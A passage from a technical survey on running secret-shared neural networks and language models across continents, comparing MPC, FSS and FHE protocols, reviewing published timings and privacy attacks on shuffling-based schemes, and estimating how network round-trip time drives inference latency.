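*c*₀ + *c*₁*s* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₁*s*₂

Canada computes *c*₁*s*₁ and Japan computes *c*₁*s*₂. Each adds a little noise to its result to hide its share of the key, then sends the result to the user, who adds everything up. This takes one exchange per output, or one per token for generated text. At the Toronto–Tokyo RTT of 159 ms, 100 tokens would add 16 seconds of waiting, whereas the secret-sharing example in the previous section needed 18 seconds for a single layer. The key holders could also refresh a ciphertext together in one exchange, which would save computing time wherever bootstrapping is slower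 than a round trip.

Shared decryption creates a new risk because the server, which has all the encrypted weights, could submit one for decryption as if it were an answer. Canada and Japan would therefore have to check where each ciphertext came from before helping to decrypt it. Each could do this by repeating the encrypted computation and comparing the results, but then every country would have to run the full computation.

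### Replacing the nonlinear operations

Diaa and colleagues replace every ReLU with a polynomial of degree four, which takes one round instead of nine. If Canada's share is *p* and Japan's is *q*, then

(*p* + *q*)⁴ = *p*⁴ + 4*p*³*q* + 6*p*²*q*² + 4*pq*³ + *q*⁴

Canada can compute every power of *p* by itself, and Japan can do the same for *q*. Each mixed term is then one product of a number Canada knows and a number Japan knows, and the holders can do all these multiplications in the same round.

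Their polynomial, 0.3145 + 0.5*x* + 0.15625*x*² − 0.00293*x*⁴, resembles ReLU only between −5 and 5. At 5 it gives 4.9, but at 10 it gives −8.4. In a deep network, one such error feeds into the next layer, and the values soon become extremely large. This problem had prevented earlier attempts from training networks with more than 11 layers. Diaa and colleagues add a penalty during training that grows with the tenth power of each activation's input, so the model learns to keep those inputs within the range. This worked in networks of up to 110 layers, but it reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, their model scored 77.7%, against 80.8% with ordinary ReLUs. On a smaller test, the accuracy of an older type of network fell from 70.9% to 66.3%.

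These image classifiers had at most 23 million weights, and transformers pose a different problem. In the transformer layer counted in the previous section, softmax takes 76 of the 114 rounds, while a one-round GELU would save only 13. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) notes that crude polynomials for softmax and GELU noticeably reduce accuracy, even after the altered model is trained to imitate the original. More accurate versions use different polynomials for different ranges, but the holders then need comparisons to choose between them, which brings back many of the rounds. SHAFT, a 2025 system, may avoid this, since Ma and colleagues describe it as computing softmax in a constant number of rounds.

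Some researchers instead remove some of the nonlinear operations. This reduces the data sent, but it shortens the wait only if they remove every activation in a layer, because all the activations in a layer share the same rounds. None of these changes exposes the weights, but the owner usually has to retrain the model, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

### Publishing part of the model

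Secure computation takes much less time if the weights are public. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol in which a user sends hidden queries to two non-colluding servers that run an open model. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, the FSS system that Ma and colleagues built on, and the servers do no more work than they would for ordinary queries. It also lets the user check the answer. A scheme that keeps a model away from governments cannot publish all the weights, but it could publish some layers.

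The saving depends on where the public layers are. If the first 8 of 32 layers are public, the user can run them locally and share only the result, which removes a quarter of the rounds. Public layers in the middle save much less. They remove only the rounds for multiplying by weights, because the values passing through them are still secret. If the last layers are public, the user could run those too, but would then see the exact output of the secret layers, which would make it easier to train a replacement for them.

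Ideally, the owner of a private model would publish only the knowledge that public models already contain and protect the rest. Li, Guan and colleagues considered this approach, but concluded that nobody can clearly separate the two kinds of knowledge in the weights, and that any leak could have unforeseen consequences.

### Showing one party shuffled values

PermLLM (Zheng et al.) lets one party compute the nonlinear functions on readable numbers in a scrambled order. If the intermediate values are 3, −1 and 4, for example, that party might see 4, 3 and −1. The model's provider has readable weights, the user has the text, and the two hold shares of all intermediate values. A third party supplies random masks beforehand.

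The user masks its shares and sends them to the provider. The provider adds its own shares, shuffles the result in an order only it and the third party know, and sends it back. The user removes the remaining mask, sees 4, 3 and −1, and applies ReLU to get 4, 3 and 0. The user and provider then reverse the shuffle on masked values, which leaves them with shares of 3, 0 and 4. This takes three messages in a row, or one and a half round trips, however complicated the function is. It also works for softmax if the provider shuffles the scores within each row and then shuffles the rows. PermLLM uses this method to get down to about three seconds per token on a short link.

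The protection depends on the number of possible orders. *CENTAUR* (2024), which also relies on shuffling, argues that 768 values are hard to unscramble in practice because they have 768! possible orders (768 × 767 × 766 and so on). The paper also tests two attacks on its own scheme, both of which failed.

But an attacker who knows the model's weights does not need to find the order. *Hidden No More* (2025) describes an attack that recovers users' prompts almost perfectly from shuffled intermediate values. Two different prompts practically never produce the same values, so the attacker can guess the first token, run the model on it and check whether the values match. Sorting both lists before comparing them cancels the effect of the shuffle. The attacker then recovers the remaining tokens one at a time, which takes at most 32,000 guesses per token with a vocabulary of 32,000. *Cascade*, a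 paper from Ritual, the company behind the attack, lists PermLLM and Centaur among the schemes the attack broke.

In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found another weakness by attacking KV-Cloak, which shuffles and disguises the data a model stores about earlier tokens. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token, which makes all the rows of stored data identical. Shuffling them then changes only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row, so a block of 16 rows has 16 possible arrangements instead of 21 trillion. Subtracting one arrangement from another exposes the secret settings, which KV-Cloak also uses for other people's requests.

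In tests on 3,000 real prompts, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in each block, but not their order. A language model then put the tokens into a plausible order, producing text close in meaning to the original. The attack requires public weights and secret settings that stay the same between requests. Yi and colleagues confirmed that repeated tokens defeat the shuffle in PermLLM as well.

If the weights are secret-shared, no holder can test guesses this way, but shuffled values could expose the weights instead. Zheng and colleagues hide the model's final scores from the user, because a user who collected enough of them would learn about the weights. The same risk applies to other layers. Someone who sees a matrix's inputs and outputs can solve for its entries, and 4,096 suitable examples are enough for a matrix with 4,096 inputs. Shuffling makes the equations harder to set up, but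 a holder who can also submit prompts might get around that, as Yi and colleagues did.

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each party the values for only some of the tokens. The paper reports that this resists a generalised version of the attack and is orders of magnitude faster than MPC, but it has no cryptographic guarantee. It protects the user's text but not the weights, which the parties need in readable form.

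### Checking several tokens at once

A language model normally goes through all its rounds for each new token, but it can process several tokens in the same rounds. Speculative decoding uses this to save time by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one run. If the large model rejects the fourth token, the user keeps the first three and gets a replacement for the fourth from the same run. With the right acceptance rule, the text is statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone.

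Li, Guan and colleagues built POST, a version for secret-shared values. The user runs a public draft model on their own computer, and the private model's probabilities stay in shares. The standard rule compares a random number with *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability the private model gives to a drafted token and *q* is the draft model's. Division is slow on shares, so the user multiplies *q* by the random number instead, and the parties only check whether the result exceeds *p*. They also select the drafted token's probability before the comparison, so they don't have to compare all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. On a simulated link with a one-way delay of 40 ms, these changes cut the time to check eight drafted tokens from 46.6 seconds to 4.1 seconds.

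On a faster simulated link, running the private model on eight tokens took only 1.2 times as long as running it on one. If the private model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, eight drafts yield (1 − 0.8⁹) ÷ 0.2, or about 4.3 tokens per run on average. Dividing by the 1.2 times longer run, the system would be about 3.6 times as fast. Li, Guan and colleagues report speedups of 2.1 to 6.0 times across three pairs of models and two simulated networks. After training on the private model's outputs, their draft models had acceptance rates of 52% to 84%.

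In POST, one server owns the private model, but the method should work just as well with shared weights, because the number of rounds does not depend on the number of tokens in either case. However, the draft model itself reveals information about the secret model. If a small public model correctly predicts four out of five of the secret model's tokens, anyone can copy that much of its behaviour. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) warns that an observer who can count the tokens accepted in each run, or measure the size of the data packets, could infer private details of a prompt and sometimes the whole text. Sending the same amount of data in every run would hide the packet sizes, but an observer could still count the runs.

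*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) tests a related method that does not use MPC, over a real internet link with an RTT of about 80 ms. A local computer runs the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, an open model, and a cloud server runs the 28 layers in between. Each token needs one round trip, in which the two machines exchange about 8 kilobytes of readable intermediate values.

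The system produced 8.3 tokens per second when it generated them one at a time. It reached 9.3 when it also guessed short sequences from patterns in its own earlier attempts, without a draft model, and accepted an average of 1.21 tokens per run. In a separate comparison with longer guesses, the system gained most on code, where it accepted 1.43 tokens per run. On creative writing it accepted only 1.12 and became slightly slower, because checking the extra guesses took more time than they saved.

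The cloud server can read the weights of its 28 layers, and the intermediate values reveal much of the text. Cunningham trained a simple attack on about 880 examples, and it recovered 59% of the tokens when the local computer ran two layers before sending anything, and 35% when it ran eight. Two of the three more sophisticated attacks in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reconstructed over 90% of the prompt. Two governments that divided a model by layers could therefore have a usable chatbot across an ocean, but each would have a readable copy of its part of the weights.

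## Tests with servers on different continents

Seo and colleagues measured the effect of distance most directly, because they secret-shared whole neural networks and then moved the servers. They used Knott and colleagues' framework to split two image classifiers between three servers rented from Amazon. The classifiers were LeNet, from the 1990s, with about 60,000 weights, and ResNet-18, from 2015, with about 11 million. Each test classified one image, and each reported time is the average of three runs.

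| Location of the three servers | RTT (ms) | Bandwidth (gigabits per second) | LeNet (s) | ResNet-18 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre zone in Stockholm | 0.20 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 6.16 |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.16 | 4.9 | 0.59 | 7.11 |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 | 0.9–2.7 | 9.13 | 43.88 |
| Seoul and Stockholm | 250 | 0.12 | 72.67 | 309.91 |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 | 0.095–0.18 | 83.62 | 365.97 |

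Between Seoul and Stockholm, LeNet took 234 times as long as in a single zone, and ResNet-18 took 50 times as long. Distance added more time to ResNet-18 (304 seconds, against 72 for LeNet), but its ratio is smaller because it already took six seconds in a single zone. Most of those six seconds went to computing, which takes equally long at any distance. Slowdown ratios are therefore hard to interpret without the local time. If faster servers had cut ResNet-18's local time to one second, its ratio would have risen to about 300, although a user would have waited almost as long for a result between Seoul and Stockholm.

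### How much of the delay was waiting

The long links had both a higher RTT and lower bandwidth, and Seo and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects. However, their two Stockholm placements had the same bandwidth, so dividing the difference in running time by the difference in RTT gives the number of effective round trips. An extra 0.96 ms of RTT added 0.28 seconds to LeNet and 0.95 seconds to ResNet-18, or about 290 and 990 effective round trips.

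These two numbers are enough to predict the waiting time on the other links. The table below multiplies them by the RTT of the slowest pair of servers and adds the local running time. It does not account for lower bandwidth.

| Location of the servers | LeNet, predicted (s) | LeNet, measured (s) | ResNet-18, predicted (s) | ResNet-18, measured (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 9.5 | 9.1 | 38 | 44 |
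| Seoul and Stockholm | 73 | 73 | 253 | 310 |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 86 | 84 | 298 | 366 |

The predictions for LeNet are within 5% of the measurements, so waiting explains nearly all of its delay. ResNet-18 took 6, 56 and 68 seconds longer than predicted. If the servers spent that time sending data at the speed of the slowest link, they sent about 0.7, 0.85 and 0.8 gigabytes. The program should send the same amount of data wherever the servers are, so the rough agreement between these figures supports dividing the delay into waiting and sending in this way. Between Seoul and Stockholm, ResNet-18 spent about 80% of its time waiting and most of the rest sending data. The 80% figure could easily be off by a tenth, because it depends on a difference of less than a millisecond between two links in one city.

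The number of round trips is several times higher than a forecast based on the published two-party counts would have given. ResNet-18 has 17 ReLU steps in sequence, which works out at about 58 effective round trips for each ReLU and the matrix product before it. Knott and colleagues list eight rounds for a ReLU with two parties. Three parties need more because they must add three shares in binary instead of two, but that would roughly double the count at most. The way the software passes messages between three machines may account for much of the rest.

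Seo and colleagues also had the servers run three models on the same image and average the predictions. With servers in Seoul and Stockholm, this took 218 seconds for LeNet and 933 seconds for ResNet-18, almost exactly three times as long as one model, because their program runs the models one after another. No model depends on another's result, so the servers could have sent the messages for all three together, which would have cut about 145 seconds from the LeNet time.

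The servers were among the smallest that Amazon rents out, with two virtual processors and one gigabyte of memory. Even infinitely fast processors would have saved at most 0.3 of the 73 seconds that LeNet took between Seoul and Stockholm, and at most 6 of the 310 seconds that ResNet-18 took.

A bigger limitation is that neither network is a language model. A transformer has to compute softmax in every layer, which neither LeNet nor ResNet-18 does. Normalisation also needs more communication in a transformer, because it calculates new statistics for each token, while ResNet-18 uses statistics fixed during training and needs no messages for this step. A language model also has to run once for every token it writes, rather than once per image like a classifier.

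### Prediction systems from 2019 and 2020

Cryptographers had already run secret-shared models across continents, but the models were much simpler. *ASTRA* (2019) describes a system tested on Microsoft's cloud with three servers, one each in South East Asia, northern Europe and the north-central United States. Round trips took 82 ms between Europe and the United States, 202 ms between Europe and Asia, and 230 ms between the United States and Asia. Each link carried 25 megabits per second.

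The model's owner splits the weights among the servers, and the scheme is secure as long as no two servers collude. The tested models do little more than multiply each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight and add up the products. A classifier also checks whether the total is positive. The researchers compared their system with earlier protocols run on the same machines. They also timed AES, a standard cipher that cryptographers often use as a benchmark. The times below are for the online phase with semi-honest servers.

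| Task | New system, local network (ms) | New system, three continents (s) | Earlier protocol, three continents (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Weighted sum and sign | 1.58 | 0.55 | 1.61 |
| AES encryption | 255 | 3.19 | 8.96 |

The new system is faster because only two of its three servers exchange messages in most rounds. The researchers put those two in Europe and the United States, so most rounds took 82 ms. In the earlier protocols all three servers communicate in every round, and each round took 230 ms. The same approach would help the Canadian, Japanese and Brazilian holders from the earlier example. If only the Canadian and Japanese holders exchanged messages in most rounds, most round trips would take 159 ms instead of 271 ms.

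Both AES times almost exactly equal 39 round trips, on the 82 ms link for the new system and the 230 ms link for the old one, which leaves no time for computing. Yet the same job took 255 ms on the local network, where 39 round trips take only 18 ms. The local and cloud machines were different models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The long-distance figures are therefore better evidence of the time spent waiting for messages than of the total running time.

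Checking a sign loses most of the advantage because the third server, in distant Asia, has to take part. The other two servers agree on a random number *r* and reveal *r* times the secret number to the third. The third server shares the sign of the product, and the other two correct it if *r* was negative. This takes only two rounds, but both involve the third server. One round at 82 ms for the weighted sum and two at 230 ms for the sign add up to 0.54 seconds, close to the 0.55 in the table.

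The shortcut gives the wrong answer whenever the product wraps around. In the earlier arithmetic that wraps around at 100, 5 times 13 is 65, which stands for −35, so two positive numbers produce a negative one. The shortcut also reveals when the secret number is 0, because the third server then sees a 0 whatever *r* is. A network with thousands of ReLUs would probably need the slower method of merging carries.

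*ASTRA* is also one of the few papers to report real long-distance timings with protection against a cheating server. Computing the weighted sum and sign took 0.98 seconds online with this protection and 0.55 without it. Preparation took another 1.1 seconds with protection and 0.23 without it. In total, protection made the job take about 2.7 times as long.

In another test, the researchers cut the bandwidth of one link from 25 to 10 megabits per second. A single request took no longer, since it sends very little data. The earlier protocol's throughput fell from about 10,000 weighted sums per minute to 4,000. The new system's throughput stayed at 16,000 because it sends little data over that link.

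*SWIFT* (2020) describes a system for small neural networks and tests it on Google servers in eastern Australia, South Asia, South East Asia and western Europe, with 40 megabits per second between them. The servers find a number's sign by merging carries in blocks, which takes seven rounds for 64-bit numbers. A ReLU also requires multiplying by the result, and takes nine rounds in total. Messages to one server can wait until the end of the computation, so that server's distance from the others matters less.

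*SWIFT* also guarantees that the user gets an answer even if one server cheats, but its method is unsafe for a model split between governments. When two servers disagree about a message, the group identifies a server that must be honest. The others send it their inputs, and it finishes the computation alone on readable numbers. The paper argues that this does not breach the usual definition of security, because the chosen server is honest by assumption. But the inputs include the model's weights, so any holder could send one wrong value on purpose and cause another country to receive the complete model. Holders of a split model would be better off with a protocol that stops when it detects cheating, even though this lets any of them interrupt the service.

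### Statistics, ciphers and databases

Work outside machine learning shows how much the effect of distance depends on the type of computation. *CUSTODES* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) tests a system, also called STAR, that stops scientists from running many statistical tests and publishing only the favourable ones. The data's owner encrypts the dataset, and a group of servers records every result it reveals. The researchers placed three to five servers in various combinations of the United States, Germany, Brazil and Japan, as universities running the system might.

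The system is designed to keep communication to a minimum. Most common tests, such as a comparison of two averages, end by dividing one number by another. The scientist calculates both numbers alone using homomorphic encryption, and the servers work together only to divide them and reveal the answer. A complete test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes.

Even so, the joint phase made up a significant part of the total, although it consisted of little more than a single division. A transformer divides at least once in every layer to compute softmax, so a 32-layer model would need at least 32 divisions in sequence for each token. The test was also not fully realistic, because the encryption software could not yet split the decryption key between the servers. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used a single key and simulated that step.

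Garbled circuits avoid most of the waiting, and they have run over longer distances and with far more parties than any other method here. In *Global-Scale Secure Multiparty Computation*, Wang, Ranellucci and Katz (2017) computed AES with 128 parties on five continents in under three minutes. Their protocol stays secure even if all but one of the parties cheat.

The computation was tiny, however. AES takes about 6,400 AND gates, roughly as many as six multiplications of 32-bit numbers, whereas a language model needs billions of multiplications per token. The garbled-circuit test between Microsoft's and Google's clouds, described earlier, handled much larger circuits, but its servers were in Washington state and Oregon, with an RTT of only about 11 ms. That delay still slowed the program at first, because it waited for a reply after each batch of oblivious transfers. Sending several batches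 at once solved the problem.

Distance slows database queries much less. In *ORQ*, Baum and Buxbaum (2025) describe a system for searching and combining secret-shared tables. They ran five queries with servers in Virginia, Ohio, northern California and Oregon, with RTTs of 50 to 61 ms. They compared the times with those on a network inside Ohio that they had slowed to an RTT of 20 ms.

| Protocol | Longest time across the United States, relative to the 20 ms network |
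|---|---|
| Two parties, semi-honest | 2.4 times |
| Three parties, semi-honest | 1.7 times |
| Four parties, one of which may cheat | 1.9 times |

The RTT roughly tripled, so a program that only waited on the network would have taken about three times as long. The two-party query took 2.4 times as long, which implies that it spent about 70% of its time waiting on the 20 ms network, if bandwidth played no part. On the same assumption, the three-party protocol spent about 35% of its time waiting. Other researchers later found a security flaw in the four-party protocol, and Baum and Buxbaum expect the repaired version to be slightly slower over long links.

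The queries slow down relatively little because the tables have millions of rows. Each round sends a huge message about all the rows, so waiting for a reply takes little time compared with processing and sending the data. The full set of queries took 1.2 to 6.9 times as long on the 20 ms network as on a local network with an RTT of 0.3 ms. LeNet took 29 times as long when its servers moved from one Stockholm zone to three European cities, though its RTT also rose by more.

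Three engineering changes also helped, together making a typical query 6.8 times as fast in separate tests on a slowed-down network. Using several connections at once helped most, making the query about four times as fast. Sending the messages for each step in one batch instead of twelve sped it up by a further factor of about 1.4, and spreading the work over several processor threads by a factor of 1.2.

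A language model can get a similar benefit by serving many users in the same rounds. A single user who wants one answer is like LeNet with its single image, and the database results are little help in estimating how long that user would wait.

### The missing test

Across the intercontinental tests, waiting time rose in proportion to the RTT of whichever link the computation had to wait for. This held for neural networks of up to 18 layers and for servers as far apart as South Korea and South Africa, so the formula from the section on distance works on real connections as well as in calculations. None of these tests ran a language model. Cunningham did run one over a real 80 ms link, but each machine could read its own part of the weights.

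Much recent research on MPC uses artificial delays instead. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* reports tests with up to 63 parties on 11 servers in Alibaba's cloud, where software set the RTT to 40 ms and limited bandwidth to 100 megabits per second. That RTT is less than half what Microsoft measured between Virginia and Frankfurt, so the results are more representative of servers on one continent than on two.

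*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) ran all the parties on a single machine and used software to add a delay of 100 ms, limit bandwidth to 100 megabits per second and drop 1% of packets. These conditions are closer to a poor intercontinental connection, but the delay and loss rate stay constant, while a real connection can change route or become congested during an inference.

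In the most useful new experiment, researchers would secret-share a transformer between powerful servers on at least two continents and use it to generate several hundred tokens. They would need to report the preparation time, the online time and the amount of data sent. They should also repeat the run on a short link limited to the same bandwidth. The difference between the two runs would give the number of effective round trips directly, without relying on the two data centre zones in Stockholm.

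Ideally, separate organisations would run the servers, but in Seo and colleagues' experiment one team controlled all three and connected them through private links within Amazon's network. Government share holders would probably use different cloud companies or their own data centres, and would have to agree on software updates, firewalls and what to do when one server fails. No existing timings include the delays these arrangements could cause.

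## Tests on simulated long-distance networks

When a server moves from Stockholm to Seoul, the RTT rises, the connection carries less data, and the route can change during a test. On a simulated network, researchers can vary one of these factors while holding the others constant. Simulation also costs far less than renting servers on two continents, so most of the recent timings of MPC over long distances come from simulated networks.

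Researchers simulate distance in two ways. Some use software to delay real messages. Linux's Traffic Control (tc) tool, for example, can hold each packet for a set time and limit how much data leaves per second. The share holders run their normal program, so the running time includes any waits its designers overlooked. Others run the program on a fast connection, count the rounds and the data sent, and calculate how long both would take on a slower connection. A single run then gives estimated times for any number of simulated networks, but these leave out delays that aren't in the formula, such as those caused by lost packets or TCP connections starting slowly.

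### Four models at two distances

Huang and colleagues calculated their delays. Besides BERT-Base, they tested a smaller language model and two image classifiers, each with secret sharing, FSS and FHE. For secret sharing they used an optimised version of Knott and colleagues' framework. The table gives online times for a single input at 50 GB per second, a bandwidth high enough that sending data takes almost no time.

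| Model | Weights (millions) | Layers | Sharing, 0.02 ms RTT (s) | Sharing, 70 ms RTT (s) | FSS, 0.02 ms RTT (s) | FSS, 70 ms RTT (s) | FHE, any RTT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 20 | 0.033 | 14 | 0.017 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4 | 2 | 0.15 | 32 | 0.26 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 50 | 0.97 | 36 | 0.84 | 16 | 164 |
| BERT-Base | 110 | 12 | 5.2 | 182 | 1.3 | 33 | 149 |

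The FHE times for the two larger models are estimates. Their biggest layers would have needed 112 and 228 GB of memory, more than the graphics card had, so the researchers timed smaller layers and scaled up the results.

Dividing the extra time at 70 ms by the extra RTT gives the effective round trips.

| Model | Sharing, round trips | Sharing, per layer | FSS, round trips | FSS, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
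| ResNet-20 | 200 | 10 | 98 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 10 | 217 | 4 |
| BERT-Tiny | 455 | 228 | 76 | 38 |
| BERT-Base | 2,500 | 210 | 450 | 38 |

Within each family of models, the number of round trips per layer hardly changes. BERT-Base has 25 times as many weights as BERT-Tiny but only six times as many layers, and its waiting time is about six times as long. Waiting time therefore grows in larger models mainly because they have more layers. FHE time depends instead on the amount of computing, and rises 37-fold between the same two models.

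For BERT-Base, FSS removes about four-fifths of the waiting. Ma and colleagues' projections, which implied about 1,100 rounds, suggested it would remove half. The two teams may convert rounds into time differently. If each of the 1,100 rounds took half an RTT, the total would be 550 round trips, much closer to 450.

FHE takes the same time at any distance, so it is faster than the other methods once the link is long enough. For BERT-Base, it matches the speed of secret sharing at an RTT of about 57 ms, which is lower than the RTT of any route between Europe and North America in Microsoft's list. It matches FSS only at about 325 ms. However, the FHE server in this study holds readable weights. Encrypting them would slow FHE down and raise both RTTs.

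Faster computers would help FHE most. Huang and colleagues calculate that even if computing improved 100 times more than networks did, FHE would still struggle to match the online speed of FSS. They assume batches of 128 inputs, which share the time spent waiting for messages. But for a single text, FHE on hardware 100 times as fast would take about 1.5 seconds, while FSS would still spend 32 seconds waiting for messages at an RTT of 70 ms.

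### Processing many inputs together

With secret sharing, BERT-Base takes about 260 seconds to process a batch of 128 texts at a round-trip time of 0.02 ms, and about 440 seconds at 70 ms. The longer round trip adds about 180 seconds to the batch, almost exactly what it adds to a single text.

The delay per input is much smaller when it is spread over a batch. Across the four models, secret sharing over the 70 ms link took 35 to 424 times as long as over the short link for single inputs, but only 1.34 to 5.58 times as long for batches. The 424 figure is for ResNet-20, which takes just 33 milliseconds on the short link.

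Batching makes each user wait longer, though. Over the 70 ms link, a user whose text was in the batch would wait 440 seconds instead of 182, plus the time the other 127 texts took to arrive.

Batching also needs a lot of bandwidth to work well. It raised BERT-Base's output 51-fold at 50 GB per second, but output rose only four- or fivefold at 70 MB per second, where sending the data takes most of the time. FSS gains less from batching even on the fastest link (25-fold for BERT-Base) because it has fewer network waits to spread across the batch.

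### Keys and energy

The FSS times above leave out the offline phase. With preparation included, one text on BERT-Base at 70 ms takes:

| Bandwidth | Sharing (s) | FSS, online only (s) | FSS with preparation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MB per second | 243 | 47 | 301 |
| 1 GB per second | 187 | 34 | 55 |
| 50 GB per second | 183 | 33 | 38 |

On the slowest link, FSS loses its advantage. The differences between the rows correspond to about 17 GB of keys per text, close to the 16.8 GB of storage that Huang and colleagues report. A service answering one such text per second would need about 136 gigabits of new keys every second.

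Holders can build up a stock of keys overnight, but a busy day may use it up. In one simulation, Huang and colleagues sent 200 batches of 128 small images to ResNet-20 over the slowest link. The batches needed about 3.8 TB of keys in total. When the stock ran out, output fell from about 6 images per second to 0.4, and a batch could wait more than 300 seconds to start. Slow disks can also cause delays, even when the stock is full. Reading BERT-Base's keys at 1 GB per second adds 47% to the online time on the middle link, although a set of fast drives would avoid this.

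Preparing at night also doesn't reduce the cost. Cloud companies charge by the amount of data, so distance has little effect on the bill. Huang and colleagues assume a price of 2 cents per GB for fast connections. At that price, sending the keys for one text costs about 34 cents, and the 3.5 GB that secret sharing sends online would cost about 7 cents.

Hardware also uses electricity while it waits. According to the study's power readings, the processor, graphics card, memory and network card together draw about 30 watts when idle and around 285 when computing. To process one text with BERT-Base at 70 ms, each party would use about 1,500 joules computing and 5,300 waiting. Processing texts in batches reduces the waste, but Huang and colleagues found that idle hardware could still account for nearly half the energy used by the two smallest models. Overlapping different requests recovers less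 of the idle time on long links, because the parties soon run out of computing to do.

### When the fastest local design loses

A program that performs well on a local network can be a poor choice for a long link. *BlindStep* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets two organisations combine private lists and keep the five highest-scoring entries without revealing the rest. A language model does something similar when it picks the most likely next tokens, though the system itself isn't a neural network.

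The researchers wrote six versions in MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose MPC framework, and ran both parties on one server, using tc to impose delays. Two versions show the problem best. The "queue" first turns scores into shared bits so that each comparison needs little data. It keeps a running list of the five best entries and compares each new entry with them in turn. The "sort" keeps the scores as shared whole numbers and puts all the entries in order. It sends nearly 100 times as much data as the queue, but many of its comparisons happen in the same communication rounds. The times below are for 256 entries.

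| | Queue | Sort |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 35,587 | 20,723 |
| Data sent (MB) | 10.7 | 1,040 |
| Time with no added delay (s) | 0.72 | 7.66 |
| Time at 25 ms RTT (s) | 452 | 326 |
| Time at 50 ms RTT (s) | 897 | 559 |
| Time at 100 ms RTT (s) | 1,786 | 1,028 |

With no added delay, the queue is ten times as fast as the sort. With 100 ms of added delay, the queue takes half an hour and the sort takes 17 minutes.

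For the queue, each extra millisecond of RTT adds 17.8 seconds, the equivalent of 17,800 round trips. That is half the number of rounds, so a round in this software takes only a one-way trip rather than a full round trip.

The same figures suggest that the sort becomes faster than the queue at an RTT of about 10 ms. At shorter distances, the simulated limit of 100 megabits per second slows the sort. Without this limit, the sort would be faster from about 0.8 ms, which is less than the RTT that Seo and colleagues measured between two data centre zones in Stockholm. The best design for servers in one room might therefore not be the best for servers in different parts of the same city.

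The sort's advantage over the queue depends on the task as well as the distance. For 2,048 entries at 100 ms, the sort is only 1.14 times as fast as the queue. The sort takes twelve times as many rounds as in the smaller test, while the queue takes eight times as many.

Some of the waiting looks avoidable. The program turned the 256 scores into shared bits in 0.1 seconds with no added delay, but took 334 seconds at 100 ms. That works out at about 26 network crossings for each score, with the scores converted one after another. No conversion depends on any other, so a program that converted all the scores together might finish this step in a second or two. Developers would have had little reason to make this change for a local network, where the step is already fast.

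### Comparing frameworks

Predicting speed from a protocol's description is risky because programs differ. *Performance Comparison of Two Generic MPC-frameworks* tested several ciphers in the MP-SPDZ and MPyC frameworks and concluded that the ciphers' performance was hard to estimate from their algorithms without implementing them.

In *Benchmarking Secure Multiparty Computation Frameworks for Real-World Workloads in Diverse Network Settings*, Harth-Kitzerow, Schiller and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to four frameworks: HPMPC, MPyC, MP-SPDZ and MOTION. They studied more than 50 applications of MPC, derived six typical tasks from them and programmed these tasks in each framework. Their tests vary delay, bandwidth, packet loss and input size. Using the same tasks for every framework avoids much of the difficulty that Das and colleagues had in comparing systems for transformers.

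Skuta (2025), in *Enabling Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, also examined delay and packet loss, but for neural networks. He found that models designed for devices with limited resources have clear benefits under MPC too. Those benefits may be smaller on a long link if the models have as many layers as larger ones, since the number of layers largely determines how many times the parties must wait for each other's messages.

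Some studies focus on bandwidth rather than delay. In *SoK*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) measured how long comparisons, sorting and two kinds of multiplication took under a range of protocols, at 1 to 20 gigabits per second. They found that changing the bandwidth alone can change which protocol is fastest. They don't list delay among the conditions they varied, so their rankings are a better guide for servers in one region than for servers on different continents.

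### What researchers call a wide-area network

Many simulated WANs have much shorter delays than an intercontinental link. Baum and Buxbaum's slowed-down network had an RTT of 20 ms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who ran the Alibaba cloud tests mentioned earlier, used 40 ms in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026). *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which adapts a language model whose weights are split into shares held by two servers, uses one link with an RTT of 40 ms and another with 80 ms. The last column below shows how long BERT-Base's 2,500 round trips would take at each RTT.

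| Test | RTT (ms) | Bandwidth (megabits per second) | Waiting for BERT-Base (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| *SecP-Tuning*, shorter link | 40 | 200 | 100 |
| Huang and colleagues | 70 | 560 to 400,000 | 175 |
| *SecP-Tuning*, longer link | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| Liu, Tan and colleagues | 25 to 100 | 100 | 63 to 250 |
| Seo and colleagues, real link from Seoul to Stockholm | 250 | 120 | 625 |

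Anyone who applies a result from a 40 ms link to Seoul and Stockholm should expect about six times as much waiting.

Low bandwidth also makes these tests misleading. On a link with an RTT of 40 ms and 100 megabits per second, running BERT-Base would take 100 seconds of waiting for round trips and 280 seconds of sending its 3.5 GB. On a well-tuned intercontinental link with an RTT of 250 ms and one gigabit per second, it would take 625 seconds of waiting and only 28 of sending. A designer who tested on the first link would try to send less data, even if that added rounds, and would make the program slower on the second.

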